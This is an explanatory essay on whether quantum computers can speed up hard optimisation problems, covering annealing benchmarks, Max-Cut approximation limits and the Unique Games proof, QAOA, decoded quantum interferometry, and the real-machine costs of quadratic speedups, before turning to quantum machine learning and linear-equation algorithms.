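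D-Wave can fairly reply that its customers don't need a polynomial-time guarantee, since the classical solvers that companies rely on for NP-hard problems don't offer one either. A phone company that replans its network every few minutes has a particular kind of problem, of a particular size. A machine that reliably found slightly better plans in the available time would be worth paying for, even if its advantage disappeared at a million variables.

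Denchev and colleagues similarly argued in 2015 that a large constant speedup can be valuable even if the quantum and classical methods scale alike. They also warned against extrapolating from old hardware. Tests on D-Wave's previous chip had led them to expect a 10,000-fold speedup over simulated annealing at 1,000 variables. The next chip was colder and less noisy, and its speedup was more than 100-million-fold. Future chips could exceed projections again, although classical methods have also improved after each announcement.

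This defence calls for a different test from the one in 2014, comparing the annealer's total time and cost, including programming and readout, with those of the best classical solver on the customer's own problems. An annealer that passed would be a useful heuristic, and an AI agent at a company like AT&T could use it like any other optimisation software. It still wouldn't be the machine in the popular argument, which has to solve hard problems that ordinary computers can't.

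## Whether quantum computers could find good approximate answers

People who accept that quantum computers probably can't solve NP-hard problems exactly can fall back on the weaker claim that good answers are enough, as D-Wave did in 2007. Tests of annealing machines are evidence about that claim only for the particular devices and problems tested. Theorists can also work out how good an answer an algorithm could guarantee on every input, and proofs released in October 2026 establish that limit almost exactly for a large family of problems.

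### Cutting a pentagon

The standard example is **Max-Cut**, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a ring of five points joined by five links, alternating between the groups leaves one link joining two points in the same group, because five is odd. The best cut therefore has four links.

An algorithm's **approximation ratio** is the value it guarantees divided by the best possible value. Putting each point in one of two groups at random cuts each link with probability one half. In the pentagon, this cuts 2.5 links on average, or 0.625 of the best cut. In other networks the best cut can contain every link, so random choice guarantees a ratio of only 0.5.

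In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It gives each point an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. A link between two points whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 for opposite arrows and 0 for identical ones. An ordinary computer can find the arrows with the highest total score in polynomial time, using a technique called semidefinite programming. The method then cuts the space in half through the centre in a random direction, and the points whose arrows fall in the same half form a group.

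For the pentagon, the best arrows lie in a plane with linked arrows 144 degrees apart. Each link scores 0.905, for a total of 4.52. A cut corresponds to an arrangement in which each arrow points one way or exactly the opposite way, so no cut can have more than 4.52 links. The random slice separates two linked arrows with probability θ/180, which is 0.8 here, so it cuts four links on average, the most any cut can have.

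The guarantee comes from comparing a link's chance of being cut with its score. At 144 degrees, the chance is 0.884 times the score. The ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees, where the chance is 0.742 and the score is 0.845, a ratio of about 0.878. For every network, the method therefore cuts on average at least 0.878 times as many links as the best cut.

### The Unique Games proof

For three decades nobody beat 0.878 on general networks, and nobody could prove that it was the limit. The best NP-hardness proof ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). A quantum algorithm with a guarantee of 0.9 would have fallen between these two ratios, so it might have been possible even if quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems.

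The **Unique Games Conjecture**, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implied that the gap wasn't real. It concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where only remainders after division by a prime p count. With p = 5, the equation x − y = 2 allows x = 3 and y = 1, or x = 0 and y = 3. The value of one variable always fixes the other. If some assignment satisfies every equation, a program can find it by trying each value for one variable and following the equations from there. But if a few equations have to fail, the program will soon follow one of them by mistake and get later values wrong. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz stated a version of the conjecture for a talk announced on Aaronson's blog. It says that if p is large enough, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1% of the equations, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of them.

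Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the exact limit for Max-Cut. Roughly, they replace each variable with a set of points, one for every string of p bits, where each bit position stands for one possible value of the variable. They link strings that differ in about 84.5% of their bits. Dividing the strings by a single bit, say the fourth, then cuts about 84.5% of the links, and the choice of bit gives a value for the variable. A division that doesn't depend heavily on any one bit, such as putting strings with mostly 1s in one group, cuts at most about 74.2%. A cut noticeably better than 74.2% would therefore reveal a good assignment for the equations. Dividing 74.2% by 84.5% gives the limit of 0.878.

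Prasad Raghavendra then extended the result to every constraint satisfaction problem, meaning any problem whose constraints each involve a fixed number of variables. If the conjecture is true, semidefinite programming followed by a suitable random rounding gives the best possible ratio for all of these problems, as Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*.

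OpenAI's internal model proved the conjecture in 2026. Dor Minzer, a leading expert at MIT, heard rumours of a proof on 11 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. OpenAI released its proof on 6 October along with hundreds of other results, which took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Lean checked the proof. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. After weeks of study with Khot, Minzer and others, she identified the proof's main innovation as a new kind of error-correcting code. She also noted that OpenAI had proved the best possible hardness results for Max-Cut and all other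 constraint satisfaction problems without relying on the conjecture.

These proofs give an ordinary polynomial-time program that turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. If the formula has a solution, some cut contains about 84.5% of the links; otherwise, no cut contains more than about 74.2%. If a quantum algorithm guaranteed a ratio of 0.9 on every network, it would cut at least 0.9 × 84.5%, or about 76%, of the links when the formula has a solution. No cut that large exists when it has none, so counting the links in the algorithm's cut would decide 3-SAT, and NP would lie inside BQP. The argument works for any guarantee above 0.878, because the program can bring the two percentages as close as needed to values whose ratio is 0.878.

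So guaranteeing slightly better cuts would be as hard as solving the problem exactly, and the fallback claim, if it covers every input, is no easier to satisfy than the original. The same is true of other problems. For 3-SAT, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than the seven eighths of clauses that random guessing satisfies. In the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link in a network, repeatedly picking an untouched link and choosing both its ends never uses more than twice as many points as necessary. No polynomial-time algorithm, quantum or ordinary, can guarantee a factor clearly below two unless it also solves NP-complete problems.

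A slightly better guarantee is possible for networks where every point has few links. When no point has more than d links, Buhai and colleagues raise the guarantee for ordinary computers above 0.878 by an amount of order 1/(d log d). They also show that an improvement larger than order (log d)²/d cannot be achieved unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms. Raghavendra had conjectured a much larger achievable improvement, of order 1/√d. A quantum algorithm could still beat the ordinary guarantee without solving NP-complete problems, but only by increasing an already small term by logarithmic factors.

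### The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm

Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann introduced the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm, or **QAOA**, in 2014. It resembles a short, adjustable version of adiabatic computing, built from gates. For Max-Cut, it works as follows:

1. One qubit stands for each point, with 0 and 1 as the two groups. Hadamard gates put all possible divisions into equal superposition.
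2. A circuit turns the direction of each division's amplitude by an angle γ for every link that the division cuts. The sizes of the amplitudes stay the same.
3. A second circuit rotates every qubit by an angle set by β, which mixes the amplitude of each division with those of divisions that place some points differently. Contributions now add up or cancel according to the directions from step 2.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 for p rounds, with a separate γ and β for each round, and then measures the qubits.
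5. An ordinary computer counts the cut links, adjusts the angles to raise the average, and runs the circuit again.

Two points joined by one link can be divided in four ways, each with amplitude 1/2. If γ is a quarter turn and β is a sixteenth of a turn, the contributions to 00 cancel exactly (0.354 − 0.354 = 0), and so do those to 11. After one round, the user therefore always reads 01 or 10, both of which cut the link.

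In larger networks, neighbouring links compete. With the best angles, one round on the pentagon cuts 3.75 links on average, compared with 2.5 for random choice and four for the Goemans-Williamson algorithm. One round also cuts 75% of the links in a ring of 1,000 points, although putting alternate points in opposite groups cuts them all. Qubits influence only their neighbours in each round, so after one round no qubit carries any information about whether the ring has an even number of points. More rounds help, and with enough of them QAOA can approximate a slow adiabatic run and approach the best cut. But that may take exponentially many rounds, for the same reason that the adiabatic method may be slow.

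Farhi and colleagues proved that one round guarantees a ratio of 0.692 on networks where every point has exactly three links. This is well below the 0.878 that an ordinary computer can guarantee on any network.

They had more success, briefly, with a problem made up of equations that each say whether the sum of three bits is odd or even. Each bit appears in at most D equations, and the aim is to satisfy as many equations as possible. A random assignment satisfies half of them on average. In 2000 Johan Håstad had found an ordinary algorithm that improves on one half by an amount of order 1/D. In December 2014 Farhi and colleagues proved that a single round of QAOA improves on it by an amount of order 1/D³ᐟ⁴. For D = 10,000, ignoring constants, the improvement is 0.001 instead of 0.0001. For a few months, QAOA had the best guarantee known for this natural optimisation problem.

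Then ten computer scientists, among them Boaz Barak, found an ordinary algorithm whose improvement is of order 1/√D, or 0.01 in the same example. Farhi and colleagues sharpened their analysis, but their quantum algorithm still fell short of the new result by a logarithmic factor. Neither group could have gone much further. Luca Trevisan had shown in 2001 how to extend hardness results to problems where each variable appears in few constraints, and for these equations it is NP-hard to beat one half by much more than order 1/√D, a limit the ordinary algorithm had already reached up to a constant.

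### Random instances

QAOA might still do better on typical inputs than its guarantees suggest. On random networks with many links per point, however, ordinary computers can already get as close as the user likes to the best cut, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics about how the near-best cuts are arranged. They do this with algorithms that build on work by Andrea Montanari and pass messages between neighbouring points. On these networks, QAOA could therefore find cuts that are at most slightly better.

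The most encouraging results come from random 8-SAT, a problem where approximate answers don't count. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* reports that, with the number of clauses set near the threshold where solutions disappear, QAOA with 14 rounds finds a full solution in a time that grows as 1.23ⁿ, compared with 1.25ⁿ for a strong classical local search program. At 100 variables, that difference is a factor of about five. Amplitude amplification lowers QAOA's figure to 1.11ⁿ, but most of this further gain comes from Grover's method, which would bring the classical program to about 1.12ⁿ if it worked equally well there. The QAOA and classical rates are both at least partly empirical, and neither comes with a proof that nothing faster exists.

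### Turning optimisation into decoding

Quantum optimisation long relied mostly on adjustable circuits like QAOA or on using Grover's search to speed up ordinary algorithms, as Bollmann and Hess point out in *Benchmarking Techniques for Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026). *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) presented a different kind of algorithm, DQI, which uses the quantum Fourier transform, as Shor's algorithm does.

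DQI is easiest to follow for equations about whether sums of bits are odd or even. It aims to prepare a superposition in which assignments that satisfy many equations have large amplitudes. If each assignment's amplitude is a degree-ℓ polynomial in the number of equations it satisfies, the Fourier transform of the superposition involves only selections of at most ℓ equations. The computer can prepare a superposition of these selections directly. For each selection, it adds the equations together, which cancels any variable that appears twice, and records the variables that remain.

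The computer must then erase its record of the selection, as Grover's search erases its intermediate results. This requires working out, from the remaining variables alone, which equations it selected. The same problem arises in correcting transmission errors, where the receiver sees which checks failed and has to infer which bits were flipped. A program that solves it is called a decoder. If the decoder can handle ℓ errors, the erasure works, and a final round of Hadamard gates produces the desired superposition.

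The more errors the decoder can correct, the better the answers. If m constraints each allow half of the possible values, the expected fraction that DQI satisfies is

1/2 + √((ℓ/m)(1 − ℓ/m))

which is called the semicircle law because of the shape of its graph. With ℓ = 0 it gives one half, the same as guessing.

This method is poorly suited to Max-Cut, where each link is an equation with two variables. In a triangle with points 1, 2 and 3, selecting the links 1–2 and 2–3 leaves the variables 1 and 3, but so does selecting the single link 1–3. No decoder can distinguish these selections, and most networks contain many short loops that cause the same problem. Ojas Parekh concluded in 2025 that DQI gives no quantum advantage for Max-Cut.

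### Fitting polynomials

DQI does best on **optimal polynomial intersection**, a kind of curve fitting that uses remainders after division by a prime. Given m positions and a set of allowed values at each, the task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many positions as possible. For example, suppose the prime is 7 and the allowed values are {0, 5, 6} at x = 1, {1, 2, 3} at x = 2 and {0, 2, 3} at x = 3. The line 3x + 2 equals 5, 8 and 11 at these positions, which leave remainders 5, 1 and 4, so it fits at the first two positions but not the third.

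The best known ordinary method that runs in polynomial time, due to Eugene Prange, picks n positions, chooses an allowed value at each and computes the one polynomial that passes through them. It leaves the other positions to chance. DQI's decoder can correct about n/2 errors here, so the semicircle law gives the following comparison when half of all values are allowed:

| Coefficients per position (n/m) | Guessing | Prange's method | DQI |
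|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 50% | 55% | 71.8% |
| 1/5 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 75% | 93.3% |
| 4/5 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Ordinary computers need exponential time to match DQI's scores with the methods known today. Simulated annealing doesn't help because every coefficient affects every position, so almost any small change scrambles the result.

The decoder works because the constraints all come from powers of the positions (1, x, x², and so on). Constraints with this regular structure define a Reed–Solomon code, which engineers have long known how to decode quickly. Without this structure, the advantage can vanish. *Tight inapproximability of max-LINSAT and implications for decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Schubert and Eisert, 2026) proves that for general linear constraints over a fixed set of values, beating random guessing by any constant amount is NP-hard. If DQI could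 do that on every input, it could also solve 3-SAT. Its success on polynomials doesn't contradict the earlier sections, because nobody has shown that the polynomial problem is NP-hard in the range where DQI has an advantage.

### Challenges and improvements in 2026

No theorem rules out a better ordinary algorithm for fitting polynomials, and ordinary algorithms have already beaten quantum ones on related problems. Jordan and colleagues themselves wrote a tailored classical solver that beat DQI on a problem with sparse, irregular equations. In 2022 Yilei Chen, Qipeng Liu and Mark Zhandry used a similar idea to DQI's in a quantum algorithm for finding small solutions to linear equations, a task with links to cryptography. In 2026 Robin Kothari, Ryan O'Donnell and Kewen Wu showed that an ordinary algorithm does better. According to *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection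 Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Horinaga and Yamakawa, 2026), Kothari, O'Donnell and Wu argue that their method doesn't seem to extend to polynomial fitting.

So far the quantum side of that problem has improved faster. In April 2026, Sun and Wootters proved in *On Worst-Case Optimal Polynomial Intersection* that polynomials better than DQI's exist for every choice of the allowed sets once n/m reaches 0.6225, at least when each set contains about half of the values. Their proof didn't give a way to find these polynomials, but in July two teams independently gave quantum algorithms that do. In *Efficient Exact Quantum Sampling from the Sun–Wootters Distribution for Optimal Polynomial Intersection*, Jo (2026) found an efficient way to sample from the distribution behind the existence proof, while Horinaga and Yamakawa used a decoder that lists several possible error patterns and picks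 one at random. Sun and Wootters have since improved on both with an algorithm that finds a polynomial satisfying every constraint whenever n/m is above one half. At that ratio, Prange's method satisfies about 75% of the constraints.

Sun and Wootters also proved that quantum computers need far fewer queries than ordinary ones if the allowed sets are black boxes, where each query reveals only whether a particular value is allowed at a particular position. When the sets are written out in full, the evidence for a quantum advantage is that no one has found a good ordinary algorithm, as it is for factoring. That evidence is weaker here than for factoring, because few people had reason to study this exact problem before 2024.

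### What the hardness proofs leave open

The hardness proofs apply to guarantees that hold for every input, and the inputs that defeat an algorithm can be very unlike those that arise in practice. For example, the networks behind the Max-Cut limit are huge collections of linked bit strings, which a delivery company would not need to divide in two. An algorithm can also do better than its guarantee. Goemans and Williamson's method finds the best cut of the pentagon, even though its guarantee is only 0.878. A quantum heuristic could therefore consistently beat ordinary ones on a customer's problems without contradicting any theorem, although the annealing benchmarks show how quickly such a lead can disappear.

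Raghavendra's theorem also doesn't cover every optimisation problem. The travelling salesman problem, for example, isn't a constraint satisfaction problem of the required kind, so a quantum algorithm that guaranteed shorter tours than any known ordinary algorithm would not automatically solve 3-SAT. The proofs don't apply to small gains in exponential time either, such as the one for 8-SAT.

Special families of problems are the most promising of these openings, since researchers have found one with DQI, but it is hard to match such a family to something people need. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* advises researchers to start from tasks with a known quantum advantage and look for real problems that fit them, because starting from a real problem seldom works. Most real problems lack the very specific mathematical structure that the quantum algorithm needs.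 For polynomial fitting, the possible uses it lists are in error-correcting codes and cryptography, not timetables or delivery routes.

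## What a quadratic speedup is worth on a real machine

Outside special families such as polynomial fitting, quantum computers reliably offer at most a quadratic speedup on hard problems, through Grover's search or a related algorithm. This speedup reduces the number of steps, but each step takes far longer on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one, mostly because of errors.

### Why a quantum step is slow

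Resource estimates usually assume that one in a thousand physical quantum operations fails. At that rate, a search with billions of steps would go wrong almost at once, so the computer spreads the information in one **logical qubit** over many physical qubits. It can't copy the state or measure it directly, so it uses extra qubits to measure relations within small groups, such as whether the number of 1s in a group of four is even. An unexpected result means something nearby has failed, and an ordinary program called a decoder works out the most likely error. The computer repeats these checks throughout the calculation.

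Extra qubits can also fail, so adding them helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th. Below it, the logical error rate falls roughly as (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where d is the code's distance, a measure of how many errors it can withstand. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested this on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion computer. With 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits per logical qubit (distances 3, 5 and 7), the error rate per round of checks was 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, though the last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs. Each increase in distance cut the error rate about twelvefold. If that continued, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would require distance 25, or 937 physical qubits per logical qubit.

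Gates on logical qubits add more delay. Checking a formula relies on the Toffoli gate, which computes "and" by flipping one qubit if two others are both 1. In the most widely studied codes, the computer can't apply this gate directly. It has to prepare a quantum state called a magic state, remove the errors from it, and then use it up. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, put the time for one Toffoli gate at 5.5 × d rounds of checks, where d is the code's distance. At a microsecond per round and a distance of 30, that is about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip does the equivalent operation with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond.

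### The break-even point

Suppose a quantum computer takes a time t_Q for each step of a search and an ordinary processor takes t_C to check one candidate. With N candidates and P ordinary processors, and ignoring small constants, the two times are

quantum: √N × t_Q
ordinary: N × t_C / P

The quantum computer is faster once √N exceeds P × t_Q/t_C. At that point, both sides take P × t_Q²/t_C.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and an ordinary step takes 1 nanosecond. The quantum computer is faster than one ordinary processor only when √N exceeds a million, which means a trillion candidates, or about 40 variables. At that break-even point, the quantum run lasts 17 minutes. Against a million processors, √N must exceed 10¹², which means about 80 variables, and the break-even run lasts a billion seconds, or 32 years.

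The quantum step time is squared in the formula because slower steps also raise the problem size at which the quantum computer becomes faster than the classical one. Solving that larger problem takes more steps, and each step takes longer.

### Adding more machines

Adding quantum computers also speeds up a search, but by less than adding ordinary processors does. If k ordinary processors split N candidates between them, each checks N/k, so the time falls by a factor of k. If k quantum computers do the same, each needs about √(N/k) steps, which equals √N/√k, so the time falls by a factor of only √k. Zalka proved that no other way of sharing the work in a black-box search does better.

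In the 32-year example, a hundred quantum computers would cut the time to about three years, while a hundred times as many processors would cut the ordinary search to four months. The quantum search would need a million machines to bring the break-even time against a million processors back to 17 minutes.

### Estimates for optimisation and satisfiability

Babbush and colleagues at Google used a similar formula to argue that quadratic speedups would not be enough to give early error-corrected machines an advantage over classical computers. They first considered a simple search step that needs only 100 Toffoli gates. A quantum computer would break even with one processor core after 2.4 hours, but with 3,000 cores only after a year. They considered 3,000 cores a fair comparison because the quantum computer would probably need thousands of cores just to run its decoder.

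Their more realistic case was a quantum version of simulated annealing on a spin glass with 512 bits. Each step needs about 2,600 Toffoli gates and takes 440 milliseconds, compared with 7 nanoseconds for a step of the ordinary program. Estimated gate times have fallen since then, and *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) assumes one Toffoli gate per d rounds, or 30 microseconds at distance 30. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with that figure.

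| Speedup | Gate time | Break-even against 1 core | Against 1,000 cores | Against a million cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 170 µs | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Quadratic | 30 µs | 10 days | 28 years | 28,000 years |
| Cubic | 170 µs | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 170 µs | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

A cubic or quartic speedup would change the picture completely, but nobody has shown that quantum annealing programs of this kind have one.

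The newest figures for satisfiability are less favorable to quantum computers, because checking a whole formula takes many gates. *Q-LEAK* (2026) estimates that Grover's search on a formula with 80 variables and 640 clauses needs 721 logical qubits and 3.5 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli-type gates, or about 4,000 gates per iteration. If the gates ran one after another at 30 microseconds each, the search would take about 3,300 years. The earlier comparison, in which Grover's search finished a 100-variable formula in ten days, assumed a billion queries per second, while this machine would make about eight per second.

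Schöning's random walk would need roughly three days on one ordinary core to solve a 3-SAT formula with 80 variables, assuming 100 nanoseconds per flip. The quantum version of the walk is much more competitive than Grover's search, but it would still need around 50 days if each step took as long as one check of the formula. The two versions would take equally long at about 100 variables, where each would run for several years, and only if the ordinary walk still used a single core. These are rough estimates, and a quantum circuit that ran more gates in parallel would be faster.

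Wider clauses make each check require more computation. *From Leaves to Clusters* (2026) describes a better way to build the checking circuit and applies it to random formulas with 80 variables and seven literals per clause, which have about 7,000 clauses. The full Grover search would still need 2.7 × 10¹⁷ layers of gates, which would take 8,600 years even at an optimistic microsecond per layer. For a portfolio optimisation problem in finance, *The Fast for the Curious* lists 10²⁹ gates and a running time of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ years, although it warns that newer techniques could reduce this substantially. It lists a running time of eight hours for finding the lowest energy of a molecule.

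Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made the comparison as favourable to quantum computers as they could. They imagined a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits, all able to work at once, and gates that take 10 microseconds. They compared it with a single ordinary chip that a factory could make at the time, and calculated how many logical operations each check could use if the quantum computer had to win within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the limit was 68. That is enough for a 3-SAT formula with about 23 clauses, since each clause takes two "or" operations, plus an "and" to combine it with the rest. With a cubic speedup, the limit rises to 12.5 million.

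They also found that the imagined machine would read data 10,000 times more slowly than the ordinary chip. This undermines Grover's example of the phone directory. If the names are stored on an ordinary disk, the quantum computer has to read them all before it can search them in superposition, and an ordinary computer could find the right name in one pass through the list. Quadratic speedups therefore make the most sense for problems like 3-SAT, where a short formula defines a huge number of candidates.

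### Quantum hardware at the end of 2026

No existing machine could run any of these searches. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random circuits of increasing size on leading processors to find the largest that each could complete reliably. Without error correction, Google's Willow chip completed 216 operations, an IBM processor 204 and Helios 1,504. Willow was far faster, running about 20 million operations per second compared with Helios's 300. On the same scale, factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual example of breaking internet encryption, needs about 250 million operations. If past trends continue, better physical qubits alone would not close that gap before 2050.

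Proctor and colleagues also tested a fully fault-tolerant setup on Helios with up to eight logical qubits, designed so that no single fault could cause an uncorrectable error. Its largest successful circuit had 40 operations on four logical qubits and ran at about five operations per second. This setup did much less than the unprotected one, partly because the team chose a small error-correcting code for its simplicity, but the result still shows that fault-tolerant computing is at an early stage.

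Announcements often give much larger numbers of logical qubits. PostQuantum's *Quantinuum Squeezes 94 Logical Qubits from 98 Physical* (2026) explains that the 94 came from a code that only detects errors, while a code that corrects them gave 48. With detection alone, the user has to throw away every run with a detected error. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, ran a circuit on 64 encoded qubits this way at IBM and kept about one run in 2,600. IBM (2026) announced an earlier version of the experiment in July as a demonstration of quantum advantage with 70 logical qubits. It has since turned out that ordinary computers could do the same task in about 159 hours on one graphics processor. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, point out that discarding runs can't work for long computations, because the chance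 of a run without errors falls exponentially with its length.

Real error correction is improving quickly, though. Lavasani and colleagues measured an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ for gates between two logical qubits, although they decoded after the experiment instead of during it. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports several kinds of logical gate on a 107-qubit chip without discarding any runs. None of these gates is a Toffoli gate, which needs magic states. Google made progress on magic states in October, as Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic*. Their method, magic state cultivation, grows a good magic state from a small one while checking it repeatedly. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the method used 54 of Willow's qubits and lowered the error rate to about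 10⁻⁴.

Troyer and colleagues expect useful computations to begin at around 100 logical qubits with error rates near 10⁻¹⁰, and the largest ones to need 10⁻¹⁵ or better. The 80-variable Grover search would need an error rate even lower than 10⁻¹⁵. It uses about five million times as many Toffoli gates as one run of the factoring circuit, so a machine that could break today's encryption would still be far too small for it.

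### Faster gates and larger speedups

Optimists can answer that all of this depends on present engineering. The break-even time scales with the square of the step time, so gates that are ten times faster make it a hundred times shorter. Babbush and colleagues calculated that if Toffoli gates were 100 times faster than they had assumed, the annealing program would break even against 1,000 cores in 32 days. If the gates were 1,000 times faster, it would take under eight hours. They thought going from 100 to 1,000 times faster would probably need a major breakthrough, because the computer must wait for measurements before it can continue.

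Error correction that uses fewer resources would also help. EconoTimes' *Google says quantum technique cuts errors roughly 40-fold on Willow* (2026) reports that preparing magic states could once have taken up to 95% of a quantum computer's resources. If they took less, a machine could prepare several at a time and run more gates in parallel. But the 30-microsecond figure already includes a nearly sixfold improvement, and the table's results for quadratic speedups are still discouraging against more than a few cores.

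The best-known candidate for a larger than quadratic speedup in exact optimisation is the **short-path algorithm**, which Matthew Hastings proposed and Alexander Dalzell and colleagues developed further. Like the adiabatic method, it starts from the equal superposition of all assignments. It then adds a weak energy term that favours only assignments close to the best possible. Because the term is weak, the new ground state is similar to the old one, and the computer can reach it without passing through a tiny energy gap. But the best assignment now has an exponentially larger amplitude, so amplitude amplification can finish the search in about 2^((½ − c)n) steps, for some constant c above zero.

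The proved values of c are very small, but *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* cites simulations on random problems that suggest about 2^(0.43n) steps, which at 100 variables is 128 times fewer than Grover's search. That is a better than quadratic speedup over exhaustive search. However, François Le Gall and Suguru Tamaki have since found ordinary algorithms whose guarantees beat the published ones for the short-path method on the original problems. The quantum proofs relied on there being many near-best assignments around the best one, and an ordinary program can also use these by finding one and searching near it. The new algorithms don't directly cover a later, more general form of the short-path method. That form still beats all known ordinary algorithms at finding the largest set of points with no links between them on some networks where every point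 has many links.

Even this result concerns the worst case, and the best classical method is seldom exhaustive search. According to the compendium, companies often solve problems with 100 to 1,000 variables exactly, using programs whose running time grows quite slowly. For example, the time to find the largest set of unlinked points in a random network of n points grows as about 2^(0.03n). With 1,000 points that is a billion steps, or 18 minutes on one core at a microsecond each. A quantum computer with a full quadratic speedup over that program would need about 33,000 steps. To finish in the same 18 minutes, it could take 33 milliseconds per step, which is enough time for about 1,100 Toffoli gates, or roughly one per point in the network. To match 1,000 cores, it would have time for only one gate per step.

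## Whether quantum computers would speed up machine learning

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which spend most of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, not searching for an exact optimum. A quantum computer might still train or run these systems faster, or learn things from data that ordinary computers can't. *Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) describes a large gap between these hopes and what researchers have rigorously established. The evidence is better for new kinds of learning than for faster training.

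### Why training works although it is NP-hard

A neural network consists of many simple units. One common type, the ReLU, multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training means choosing weights that make the network's errors on a set of examples small.

Finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), theorists have known this about several types of network for more than three decades. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves it even for a single ReLU.

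Suppose a ReLU has one weight, w, and should output 1 for input 1 and 2 for input −1. A positive w can fit only the first example, and a negative w only the second. The total squared error therefore has a local minimum of 4 at w = 1 and a lower minimum of 1 at w = −2. With m examples and enough inputs per example, there can be 2ᵐ different sets of examples that switch the unit on. Each set corresponds to a region of possible weights, and the best weights may lie in any of these regions.

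**Gradient descent**, the method used to train almost all modern networks, calculates the slope of the error at the current weights, takes a small step downhill and repeats. It doesn't search for the lowest point overall, so starting from w = 0.5, it settles at w = 1 and never finds the better answer. In large networks, though, it usually reaches weights that work well. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) notes that hardness proofs, along with limited practical success, helped push deep networks out of favour by the late 1990s. Deep networks later returned to favour even though nobody had solved the NP-hard problem.

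Developers want a network that does well on new examples, rather than the exact minimum itself. Weights that fit the training examples perfectly may just reproduce the errors in them, which is known as overfitting. The hardness proofs don't address this problem.

Faster exact search would therefore do little for training. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, so Grover's search would need about 2 to the power 8 billion steps to find the best one. Training by gradient descent takes perhaps a million steps. If the weights can be any real numbers, even a machine that solved every problem in NP might not find the optimum. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) notes that exact training is then probably outside NP, even for networks with only two inputs and two outputs.

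### Solving equations without reading the answer

Many simpler learning methods, such as fitting a line to data, amount to solving linear equations. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) gives a quantum algorithm whose running time can grow only as a power of log N for N equations in N unknowns. The algorithm stores the solution in the amplitudes of a quantum state, so 40 qubits are enough for a trillion unknowns.

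The equations 3x + y = 4 and x + 3y = 0 have the solution x = 1.5 and y = −0.5. The matrix of coefficients stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. The right-hand side, (4, 0), is the sum of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Dividing each part by its stretch factor gives (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1), which add up to the solution.

The quantum algorithm does the same thing with amplitudes:

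1. It prepares a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the right-hand side.
2. It uses interference, much as Shor's algorithm does to find a period, to write each part's stretch factor into extra qubits.
3. It rotates a flag qubit so that the flag's amplitude for 1 is inversely proportional to the stretch factor, then erases the factors.
4. It measures the flag. If the result is 1, which happens at best 62.5% of the time here, the remaining amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1, like the solution. Otherwise it starts again, or it uses amplitude amplification to make success more likely.

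Measuring the final state gives "x" with probability 90% and "y" with probability 10%, so the user learns the name of an unknown but not its value. Reading out all N values would take at least N runs, so the algorithm is useful only for summaries of the solution. For example, *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) points out that if every unknown is either 1 or −1, the state can be used to estimate what fraction are −1.

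The algorithm also needs quick access to the data. A short formula that generates the numbers is enough, but loading N unrelated numbers takes about N steps, which cancels the exponential speedup. In the basic version, each row of the matrix must have only a few nonzero entries, and the **condition number** κ, the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch factor to its smallest, must be small because the running time grows as κ².

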